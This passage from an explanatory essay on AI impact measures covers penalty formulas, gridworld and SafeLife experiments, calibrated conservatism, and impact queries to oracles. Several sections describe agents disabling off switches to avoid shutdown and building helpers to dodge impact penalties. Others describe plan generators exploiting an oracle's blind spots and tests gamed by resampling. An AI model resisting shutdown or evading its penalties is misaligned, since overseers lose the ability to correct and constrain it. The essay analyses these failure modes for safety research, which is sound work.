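| B: drain the lake | 2 | 12 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 1 | 1.5 |

Action A scores 1 − λ/15 and action B scores 1.5 − λ, so the agent chooses A once λ exceeds about 0.54. When λ exceeds 15, the agent does nothing. The two values have to be compared goal by goal, because they add up to 14 after either action and their totals would not distinguish A from B.

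Nearly half of B's penalty comes from a gain, the extra water. If only losses counted, B's penalty would fall from 15 to 8, and A would win only if λ exceeded about 1.07. Turner and colleagues penalize gains too because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down. After a shutdown it can achieve nothing, so hiding or disabling the off switch raises the value it can attain for almost every goal.

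Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and AUP are both cases of one formula, the value difference:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = Σₓ *w*ₓ *f*(*V*ₓ(*s*′) − *V*ₓ(*s*))

In relative reachability, *x* runs over states, each weight *w*ₓ is 1/|*S*|, and *f* keeps losses and sets gains to zero. In AUP, *x* runs over auxiliary goals, the weights are equal, and *f* takes the absolute value. Designers can mix these choices, for example by also counting gains in reachability. The two measures are most similar when AUP has one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state.

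### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. A hidden score subtracted two points if the agent jammed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocked a pallet on its way to somebody.

An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world got the best result in all five tests. An ordinary learner failed the tests with the crate, the person and the switch. Relative reachability failed with the switch and the vase, and a version of AUP that counted only losses failed with the switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it counted gains and compared each action with inaction from that moment. In these tests, those two choices probably mattered more than using goals instead of states. Five random goals were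 enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test.

A version of AUP without a world model also failed the switch test. If an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or is shut down. The version with a world model avoided this error by projecting several steps of inaction after each option.

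### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the starting point is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

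*r*(*s*) = β*D*(*s*) × Σᵢ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*)

Each future task *i* is to reach some goal state. *F*(*i*) is the probability of that task, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the reachability of its goal state, as defined above. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the goal. β sets the importance of future tasks, and *D* is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that.

This reward alone gives the agent a reason to take the sushi from the hungry person, because some future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state *s*′. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have completed it:

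*V*ᵢ(*s*, *s*′) = *E*(γ^max(*N*ᵢ(*s*), *N*ᵢ(*s*′)))

where *N*ᵢ is the number of steps to the goal. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. By the same reasoning, an agent at the lake would get no credit for saving fish that the bloom was certain to kill.

In a world without chance, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. If the real agent needs *n* steps to complete a task and the second agent needs *n*′, the reward for that task is the smaller of γ^*n* and γ^*n*′. The relative reachability penalty is γ^*n*′ minus that reward. The real agent can't affect γ^*n*′, so raising the reward is equivalent to lowering the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such a world no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, so the agent has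 no incentive to interfere.

With exact calculation, the method avoided interference in the sushi test and all side effects in tests with a vase, a box, and a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state prevented only the broken vase. In the puzzle, collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent had already lost that reward and jammed both boxes to save time. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural network that estimated the values reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04.

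### SafeLife

These worlds were tiny. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it, and the effects can spread unpredictably. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

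A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress the agent's view into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent earned its task reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It was not told about the green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far they ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

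| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state protected the green cells better in the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world kept changing by itself, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

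Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any of them can serve as a warning. However, using four or eight goals did not bring the improvement they expected from their gridworld results. When the weight λ rose well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

### Evaluators instead of goals

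An agent built on a language model usually has no table of values for auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace those values with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models or any other program that returns a number. If *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is evaluator *i*'s score for an action and *a*₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

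Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest *U*(*s*, *a*) − λΔ(*s*, *a*), where *U* is the agent's own score for the action's usefulness. People could also read the evaluators' scores directly, but here the scores only affect the agent's choice.

The method also adjusts λ automatically. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

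λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

α is the rate of loss that people are willing to accept, and η is the step size. If both are 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.09 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in ten causes a loss, which is the target. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over *n* steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof allows any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chose. It requires that the default never causes a loss and that every other action differs from it in at least one evaluator's score. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 1 and η is 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.0011 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak at first.

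Overman and Bayati tried the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of about five possible actions at each step. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted each action's ethical violations, and the action with the fewest was the default. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

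| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates came close to the targets. In the first game, the agent lost no reward at the 15% target, but in the second it lost about a fifth of its reward even at that target. The problem was also easier in the games than it would be at a lake, because the system could count every option's violations before choosing and so always had a safe default.

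A separate gridworld experiment compared automatic adjustment with a fixed λ of 0.2. The agent had to cross land where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, adjustment reduced harm from 88 to 61 in summer but increased it from 19 to 55 in winter, when the agent explored more. Overman and Bayati regard this as the right trade-off, although total harm over both seasons rose slightly, from 107 to 116.

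Adjusting λ automatically avoids having to guess it in advance, but the system learns from losses that have already happened. Overman and Bayati say this method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Their proof extends to delayed losses, but the agent keeps acting during the delay, and a fish die-off may take weeks to appear. If evaluators can't tell a harmful action from the default, they give it almost no penalty, so λ has to become very large to block it and then blocks harmless actions too.

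### Helpers that escape the penalty

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent that can build another agent can avoid the penalty. Suppose an agent earns its reward by pressing a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal is to press a red one, eight moves away. The agent incurs a penalty whenever it is closer to the red button than it would have been had it never acted. The direct route to the blue button passes near the red one, so the agent would have to take a detour of 28 moves to avoid the penalty. But it could build a helper that ignores the agent's orders and takes the direct route in nine. The helper's position doesn't change how quickly the agent could press the red button, so there is no penalty. If construction takes fewer than 19 moves, the agent does better by building the helper.

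Comparing each action with inaction from that moment can make things worse. The agent can program the helper to stand aside if the agent heads for the red button, and otherwise to do anything. The value of the red goal is calculated as if the agent heads for the red button, so it stays the same while the agent builds the helper. Afterwards the agent does nothing, which by definition has a penalty of zero. Projecting inaction further ahead limits the helper somewhat, because the agent's real behaviour then matches the projection.

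Relative reachability suffers less from this problem because it penalises losses. An agent that gave its only pair of legs to an independent helper could no longer reach the red button and would incur a penalty. However, relative reachability also leaves the agent free to gain power. Another fix would be to include whatever the helper could achieve, but this requires defining a helper. A boulder rolling towards the blue button would serve the same purpose as the helper, but the idea of what it could achieve if it tried doesn't apply to a boulder.

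In reply, Turner makes the agent's own task the auxiliary goal. A helper could then cancel the penalty only by keeping the agent from doing any better at its task than it would by doing nothing, so the agent would have no reason to build one. Critics answer that this version no longer protects against ordinary side effects, because breaking a vase need not change how well the agent can do its task.

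### Which goals, and whose

Random auxiliary goals worked in the experiments partly because the agent could perceive everything that mattered. Goals that depend only on what an agent perceives miss a poisonous gas its sensors can't detect. An agent's abilities can also differ from people's. If the agent at the waterworks locked the staff out, they would lose control of the town's water, but the agent might be able to do as much as before.

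A penalty on all change also discourages good side effects. In the chemical plant example from Lindner and colleagues, the controller would have a reason not to capture carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do it. Designers can express their preferences through the auxiliary goals, but choosing goals that work in every situation brings back the original problem of writing a complete objective. Defenders reply that an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to specify than everything people care about. That is plausible for a vase or a crate, where the same side effect hinders many goals, but less so for a choice between fish and drinking water.

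Turner himself has listed reasons for pessimism, some of which he agreed with and others he only found reasonable. A good impact measure would not teach an AI what people value. It could miss large effects if the agent predicts the world much worse than a person does. Companies under competitive pressure might drop the penalty because it takes extra computation and time, and a single developer who set it too low could cause a catastrophe. The world might also go wrong gradually as people rely on AI for more and more decisions, even if no single action has an unusually large impact.

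He later rejected the approach's assumption that a reward function specifies a system's goal. In his view, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, but the trained system need not try to maximize them. If so, adding a penalty to the reward would change the training but wouldn't guarantee that the system tries to keep its impact low.

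## Turning the penalty into a question for an oracle

Since a penalty in the reward may not determine what a trained system tries to do, people could instead write the plan themselves and ask an oracle to make the comparison. Their question would have to specify almost everything that a penalty does.

### What goes into an impact query

An impact query has six inputs. It asks for

*D*( *P*(*V* at *T* | do(*a*), *b*), *P*(*V* at *T* | do(*a*₀), *b*) )

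which is the difference between two probability distributions, one for the world with the action and one for the baseline world. The notation do(*a*) means that somebody sets the action from outside.

| Input | At the lake |
|---|---|
| Action *a* | The standard dose on 1 June |
| Baseline *a*₀ | No dose on 1 June or in the 30 days after it |
| Variables *V* | Algae, fish, tap water, bottled-water sales |
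| Horizon *T* | 1 July |
| Background information *b* | All measurements of the lake up to 31 May |
| Deviation measure *D* | The largest difference in the probability of any outcome |

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) defines a similar quantity for insurance. An AI agent pays a charge before each action that affects the outside world, such as making a payment or sending an email. The charge is the risk of loss if the agent acts, minus the risk if it takes a safe default instead, such as saving the email as a draft.

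A contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator can't choose the one with the smallest charge. The definition of the default also specifies what the agent does afterwards. At the lake, comparing a dose on 1 June with no dose on 1 June would show little if the authority would otherwise treat the lake on 2 June. The baseline in the table therefore assumes no dose for the whole month.

The deviation measure can change the answer even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a large fish die-off counts as a loss of 1. Treatment raises its probability from 10% to 25%, so the average loss rises by 0.15. Chen's main example of a risk measure gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

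ρ(*L*) = (1/γ) log *E*(exp(γ*L*))

Here *L* is the loss and γ sets the extra weight. If γ is 2, the risk rises by 0.23.

A low reported impact can also mean that the oracle can't predict the action's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI that has trouble predicting a variable will tend to give it similar probabilities with and without the action. This is useful in a penalty, because it leaves out chaotic effects, but it is dangerous in a query. If the oracle can't predict what the chemical will do to the lake bed over 20 years, its two distributions for the lake bed will be almost the same, and it will report a low impact. The authority should therefore ask to see both distributions as well as the difference between them.

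### What comes out

A single number is the most compact answer, but it takes the most work to compute. With the deviation measure in the table, the oracle needs the probability of every combination of values in both worlds. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, and 40 have about a trillion. The authority also can't check the number afterwards, because it will see only the treated lake or only the untreated one.

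The probability of a named harm is easier to produce and to check. The authority asks how likely a large fish die-off is with and without treatment, and the oracle answers 25% and 10%. People can test these answers by checking whether about 25 of every 100 treated lakes given a 25% probability have a large die-off. However, somebody has to think of the harm first and decide how many dead fish count as a large die-off.

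A ranked list of large impacts, which Yudkowsky suggested showing to operators, can include changes that nobody asked about. For the lake, using the probabilities given so far, the list would be:

| By day 30 | Untreated | Treated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lake is clear | 40% | 90% | +50 |
| Large fish die-off | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Tap water is safe | 80% | 92% | +12 |
| High bottled-water sales | 15% | 15% | 0 |

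People can quickly pick out the changes they want from the oracle's list, but they can't tell whether it omits an important one. Yudkowsky requires a safe impact measure to capture changes to every variable a human might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. These requirements conflict if the oracle's estimates are noisy. If the oracle compares 10,000 variables and wrongly reports a change in 1% of the unaffected ones, the list will contain up to 100 false entries. A higher threshold for reporting changes would remove many of them, but it would also remove small real changes.

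A list of single variables can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose the waterworks has two pumps, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing this month, so the chance that both fail is 1%. If a plan made them fail together, each pump would still have a 10% chance of failing, so neither would appear on the list. But the chance that the town loses its water would rise from 1% to 10%. The oracle therefore has to search through combinations, and to rank them it needs some information about what matters to people. For example, a one-point rise in the risk of poisoned tap water should rank above a 20-point change in the number of ducks.

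### Observation and intervention

All three kinds of answer depend on predicting what happens if somebody acts, which can differ from what usually happens where people have acted. Suppose the authority is considering a milder chemical and has records of 100 lakes with algal blooms, half of them severe.

| Bloom | Lakes | Treated | Fish collapse if treated | Fish collapse if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
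| Severe | 50 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Mild | 50 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

The fish did better with treatment in both groups. But 80% of the 50 treated lakes had severe blooms, so their overall collapse rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. Among untreated lakes it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The treated lakes did worse overall because people mostly treated lakes that were already in trouble. An oracle that reported these two rates would advise the authority against the chemical, even though it saves fish.

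To find the effect of an intervention, the oracle must leave the mix of lakes unchanged. Half of all the lakes have severe blooms, whatever anybody does about them, so

- *P*(collapse | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%
- *P*(collapse | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) explains the general method with a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes and random noise. In a model of the records, one equation makes treatment depend on the severity of the bloom. The intervention do(treat) replaces that equation with "treatment = yes" and leaves the others unchanged.

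The calculation is correct only if severity is the only thing that influenced both the treatment and the fish. If managers also preferred to treat lakes where the fish already looked ill, and nobody recorded this, the figures of 27.5% and 35% are also wrong. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. If the authority knows that its own bloom is severe, it needs the figures of 50% and 60% instead.

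Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, though they note that a causal comparison may be better. The two methods should agree in their setup, because a random event in a gas determines whether the AI starts, so learning that it started gives no other information about the world. A water authority's decision to treat a lake is not random, and it is evidence that the bloom is probably bad.

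### Definitions of harm

Two treatments can have the same effect on the death rate even if only one of them kills patients. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, so an impact query about survival has the same answer for both. Doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

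Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action *a* relative to a default action *ā* as

*h*(*a*) = *E*(max(0, *U*(*ā*) − *U*(*a*)))

For each patient, *U*(*a*) is how well off the patient is after the action, and *U*(*ā*) is how well off the same patient would have been after the default. Harm counts only losses. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has a harm of 0. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients and half of those would have lived without it. A matching formula for gains gives treatment 1 a benefit of 0.3 and treatment 2 a benefit of 0.4. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the rise in the survival rate.

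They then applied the definition to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that had the largest average effect, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. A penalty on average harm could therefore change real dosing decisions, although the size of the reduction in harm depends on how the model represents differences between patients.

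Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative could have led to a better outcome. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they apply this to the same two treatments and get different numbers.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
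| Alive before, dead after | 20% | 20% |
| Change in deaths compared with no treatment | −30 points | −30 points |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 would have cured four in five of the 20% who die after treatment 1, so 16% of patients count as harmed by treatment 1. All 20% who die after treatment 2 count as harmed because the treatment itself kills them, even those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

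They count those patients because of a standard puzzle. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so they conclude that the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by excluding some causal paths from the comparison, but people have to choose which paths. Richens and colleagues treat this choice as an input to a "harm query", along with a causal model, a utility function and a default action.

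At the lake, the chemical might kill fish on Tuesday that the bloom would have killed on Wednesday. An impact query with a 30-day horizon would show no change. That answer is right for deciding whether to treat the lake, because the fish die either way, but it may be wrong for deciding who should compensate the fishermen.

A plain before-and-after comparison performs worse than any of these definitions. It counts every fish that the bloom kills as harm from the treatment, and it misses the harm of withholding something a person is owed. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The waiter has as much money as before, but in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it seems natural to say that the customer harmed him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same act doesn't seem harmful, because the default is different.

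Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm* that comparisons of this kind can form a cycle. They invent three options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

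Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which gives each option a single score, so the rankings can't be circular. In this example, all three options have an average rank of 3.5.

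The circle arises because the comparison counts patients regardless of how much each one loses, and because the baseline changes at every step. If the authority measured every plan against the same untreated lake, as the formula from Richens and colleagues allows, each plan would have one score and no circle could occur.

A more serious difficulty is that no experiment can show the same patient or lake both with and without treatment. If die-offs occur in 10% of untreated lakes and 25% of treated ones, the share of lakes where treatment kills fish that would have survived could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. Some impact measures have the same problem. One formula from Naiff and Goel averages the differences between outcomes instead of comparing two distributions. In the earlier example, the town has a 2% chance of a hurricane either way, so the distributions are identical. But if the action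 changes which years have the storms, the two worlds still differ about 4% of the time. A query that compares distributions avoids this problem, so it is easier to answer.

### Mathematical oracles and oracles that model the world

Sarma and Hay point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that "oracle" has two meanings in AI safety research. It can mean a module that people consult for one kind of task, such as mathematics, or a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Vanessa Kosoy's comment on the laser proposal in Armstrong's post depends on this difference.

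People could give a mathematical oracle the asteroid's path, the laser's position and the equations of motion, and ask where to point the laser. The answer is correct if it solves the equations, which anybody can check by substituting it back in. The oracle needs no knowledge of people, governments or other machines. Any mistake about the world is in the equations, which people wrote and can inspect.

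If the oracle has to work out the physics itself, a coordinate counts as correct when it saves the Earth by any means, including through the unintended effects that worried Kosoy. People can't rule these out by substitution, because the only complete description of the problem is inside the oracle.

Both kinds of oracle could answer an impact query about the lake. Suppose the authority's equations assume that half of the chemical breaks down every five days. A mathematical oracle calculates that 1/64 of it will be left after 30 days. This is certainly correct for those equations, but if cold water means that half breaks down only every ten days, 1/8 will be left. The oracle also can't predict that residents will buy bottled water unless somebody has written an equation for it. It has the same weakness as a penalty based on a list, because it calculates the impact only on what people have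 already modelled. An oracle that models the world could find the omitted effects, but people would have to trust a model they did not write.

### Whether asking is safer than penalising

In either case the oracle will make some mistakes, and how much they matter depends on where the plans come from. Suppose it misses the danger in one out of every 1,000 dangerous plans. If the authority's engineers design a single treatment without consulting the oracle, and the treatment happens to be dangerous, the oracle has a 0.1% chance of passing it.

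Suppose a program generates plans and submits each one to the oracle. If it submits 10,000 dangerous plans and the oracle's mistakes are independent, the chance that the oracle catches all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. At least one dangerous plan will almost certainly pass, and on average ten will. About 700 dangerous plans are enough for an even chance that at least one passes.

The program may also submit safe plans. If 90 safe plans pass, bringing the total to about 100, a plan picked at random from that total has a 10% chance of being dangerous. But a planner picks the plan with the highest task score, so it will choose a dangerous one if drastic plans score slightly higher, as the triple dose did. If no safe plan can meet the target, every plan that passes is dangerous.

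A milder form of this problem occurs in programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that write program after program until one passes a set of tests. The tests were incomplete, so some faulty programs passed. Further attempts can't make a passing program less likely to be faulty, which limits accuracy however much computing power is available. Once they counted the harm from faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. Automatic grading accepted some solutions that manual checking did not, however many solutions the models sampled, and this happened more often on harder problems.

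In practice an oracle's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If its world model leaves out the lake bed, it might catch every plan that poisons the water directly but pass every plan that poisons the mud. A program that tried plans at random might then take longer to find the gap, but one that learned from the oracle's answers could use the gap repeatedly, and asking the oracle a second time would not help.

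People can also search for a plan that passes. Even an authority that means no harm has a 5% chance of getting a dangerous plan past the oracle within 50 versions if it rewrites the plan after each bad answer. Chen describes the statistical side of this problem. A common method for calculating upper limits on risk assumes that people choose actions without looking at the limits. If their choice depends on the limits, the usual guarantee generally fails and other methods are needed.

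Somebody could also divide a large plan into small ones. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and the same is true of a series of queries. Chen's solution is to penalize the total so far. If the penalty for a total dose of *E* is *E*², ten doses of one unit add penalties of 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100, the same as one dose of ten units. This works only if somebody keeps a single record of all the doses added to the lake. Two agencies that each asked only about their own doses could together exceed a safe total without either getting a warning.

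Asking an oracle about impact is safer if people devise a small number of plans without its help and then ask about each one. An oracle that doesn't choose the plan has no opportunity to offset the plan's effects or build a helper. But people ask only about plans that seem important enough, while a penalty applies to everything an agent does. If people connect the oracle to a program that keeps generating plans until one passes, the two together form an agent with a limit on measured impact, and it will tend to find plans whose impact the measure misses.

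## What the oracle would have to model

Even for a single plan that people wrote themselves, the oracle has to predict two worlds, one with the treatment and one without it, and both contain much more than water and algae.

### The lake and the town

Dead algae rot, and the bacteria that feed on them use oxygen that the fish need. Suppose each litre of lake water contains 8 milligrams of oxygen, most fish die if the level drops below 3, and the rotting lasts eight days. The bacteria use 1 milligram a day and the wind normally mixes 0.5 back in, so the level falls to 4 and the fish survive. In a calm week, the wind restores only 0.2 a day, the level falls to 1.6, and most fish die. A 25% chance of a calm week would therefore mean a 25% chance of a die-off.

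The oracle therefore has to model the weather as well as the chemical, and it needs accurate rates. If the bacteria actually use 1.2 milligrams a day, the level falls to 2.4 even in normal wind. An oracle that assumed a lower rate would report a risk of 25% when the fish are almost certain to die.

The town is harder to model because people react to each other as well as to the water. Shops can cope if a few residents switch to bottled water, but if many do, the shelves empty and people who trusted the tap water join the rush. The oracle would also have to know the rules that institutions follow and how strictly officials apply them. For example, a regulator might shut the waterworks if the chemical exceeds a legal limit. Markets also spread effects to other places. If the treatment uses up the region's stock of the chemical, a neighbouring lake goes untreated, and a query that lists only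 this lake's variables will not cover that effect.

### Other AI systems and the world nobody sees

Suppose the authority has two automatic dosing systems, and each will treat the lake if the other does not. If someone asks the oracle about the impact of the first system, it reports almost none, because the second would otherwise apply the same dose. It gives the same answer about the second. Yet if neither system existed, the lake would go untreated. Armstrong first noticed this problem in the case of two AIs that would each take over the other's task.

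The oracle's answers are correct, and they would help someone deciding whether to buy a second system. To learn what the chemical will do, the authority has to specify a baseline in which neither system acts. It can do this for its own systems, but it may not know which systems other organisations run or what those systems would do.

"No dose on 1 June" also fits several different worlds. If a pump broke, engineers would repair it and treat the lake the next day. If the council voted against treatment, residents might feel reassured or start to worry about the bloom. Armstrong and Levinstein note a similar difficulty with their own baseline, since people who saw the start signal fail against such long odds would probably begin to doubt their probability estimates. An intervention avoids the question of why there was no dose but can create an odd world in which the authority announces a treatment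 and then, for no reason, does nothing.

Nobody can observe the untreated lake once the authority has treated it, but other lakes can provide some evidence. If 40 lakes have blooms and the region treats 20 chosen at random, people can compare the oracle's forecasts for the other 20 with what happens there. This works only for actions that people can repeat in similar places, so it can't test the baseline for something that happens once, such as the first release of a new kind of AI system.

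### Chaos and predictable effects

Because of chaos, even a good model can't predict some effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't want to count it as high impact, because many other small events could also have swung such a close election. As with the hurricane and the tin of paint, only predictable impact counts, and the breakfast had none if Alice had a 50% chance of winning with either breakfast.

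Predictable impact depends on who is predicting. An oracle that knew the election was tied and knew how the voter reacted to apricots would rate the same breakfast as very high impact. Two oracles could therefore disagree about an action without either making a mistake, and a better oracle would rate more actions as high impact.

This is why critics object that ignorance should not excuse harm, as with the poison whose victims nobody can name in advance. But the oracle can still report a harm that is uncertain. Suppose it assigns a 20% chance to the chemical building up in the lake bed and killing the snails, which otherwise have a 1% chance of dying out. The risk with treatment is then about 21%, so the oracle reports an increase of 20 points. The harm disappears from the report only if the oracle's model leaves out the possibility of buildup or the list of variables leaves out the snails.

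### Effects in the distant future

Philosophers have studied the same problem for ordinary decisions. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children some of them conceive. Those children's lives then have consequences of their own.

Greaves argues that each generation adds more of these effects, so they don't fade like ripples on a pond. She also denies that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units away from zero. This distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The unforeseen effects will probably outweigh the help to the old lady.

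They do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference between the acts. An impact query that subtracts probabilities relies on the same reasoning.

The reasoning requires a rule for assigning equal probabilities, and the obvious rule gives inconsistent results. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you might give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because there are ten possible colours. An oracle that knew nothing about the lake bed could put the chance of harm at 1/2 (harm or no harm) or at 3/4 (harm to snails, to worms, to plants, or no harm). Greaves thinks some restricted version of the rule must be right, since medical statistics rely on one, but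 she does not know how to state it.

Greaves finds a deeper difficulty, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets prevent children from dying of malaria, which also affects the size of the population. The population effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. Assigning equal probabilities would be arbitrary here because the arguments are not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

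One response is to use a range of probabilities. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses invented numbers to work through a choice between a charity that provides bed nets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children.

| | Bed nets | Wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the child | 10 | 1 |
| Value to the future if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Value to the future if they do not | 50 | 50 |
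| Chance that they run out | 30% to 80% | 30% |
| Expected total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The range for bed nets extends above and below 6, so neither charity is clearly better. Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket" the future, which means setting aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is best. Bed nets are then better by 10 to 1. One version of their method can recommend an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Both versions can rank options in a circle, though Kollin and colleagues argue that careful planning over a sequence of choices avoids the losses this could cause.

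Bracketing some effects may help the authority decide, but an impact report should still include them. For example, treating the lake might lead farmers to use more fertiliser because they expect the authority to clear up every bloom, or it might win public support for cleaner farming. The oracle may be unable to tell which will happen, but either could change the lake more than the treatment itself. A 30-day horizon brackets both effects without anyone noticing. The oracle could instead report the 50-year effect separately, as a range.

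### How many futures to simulate

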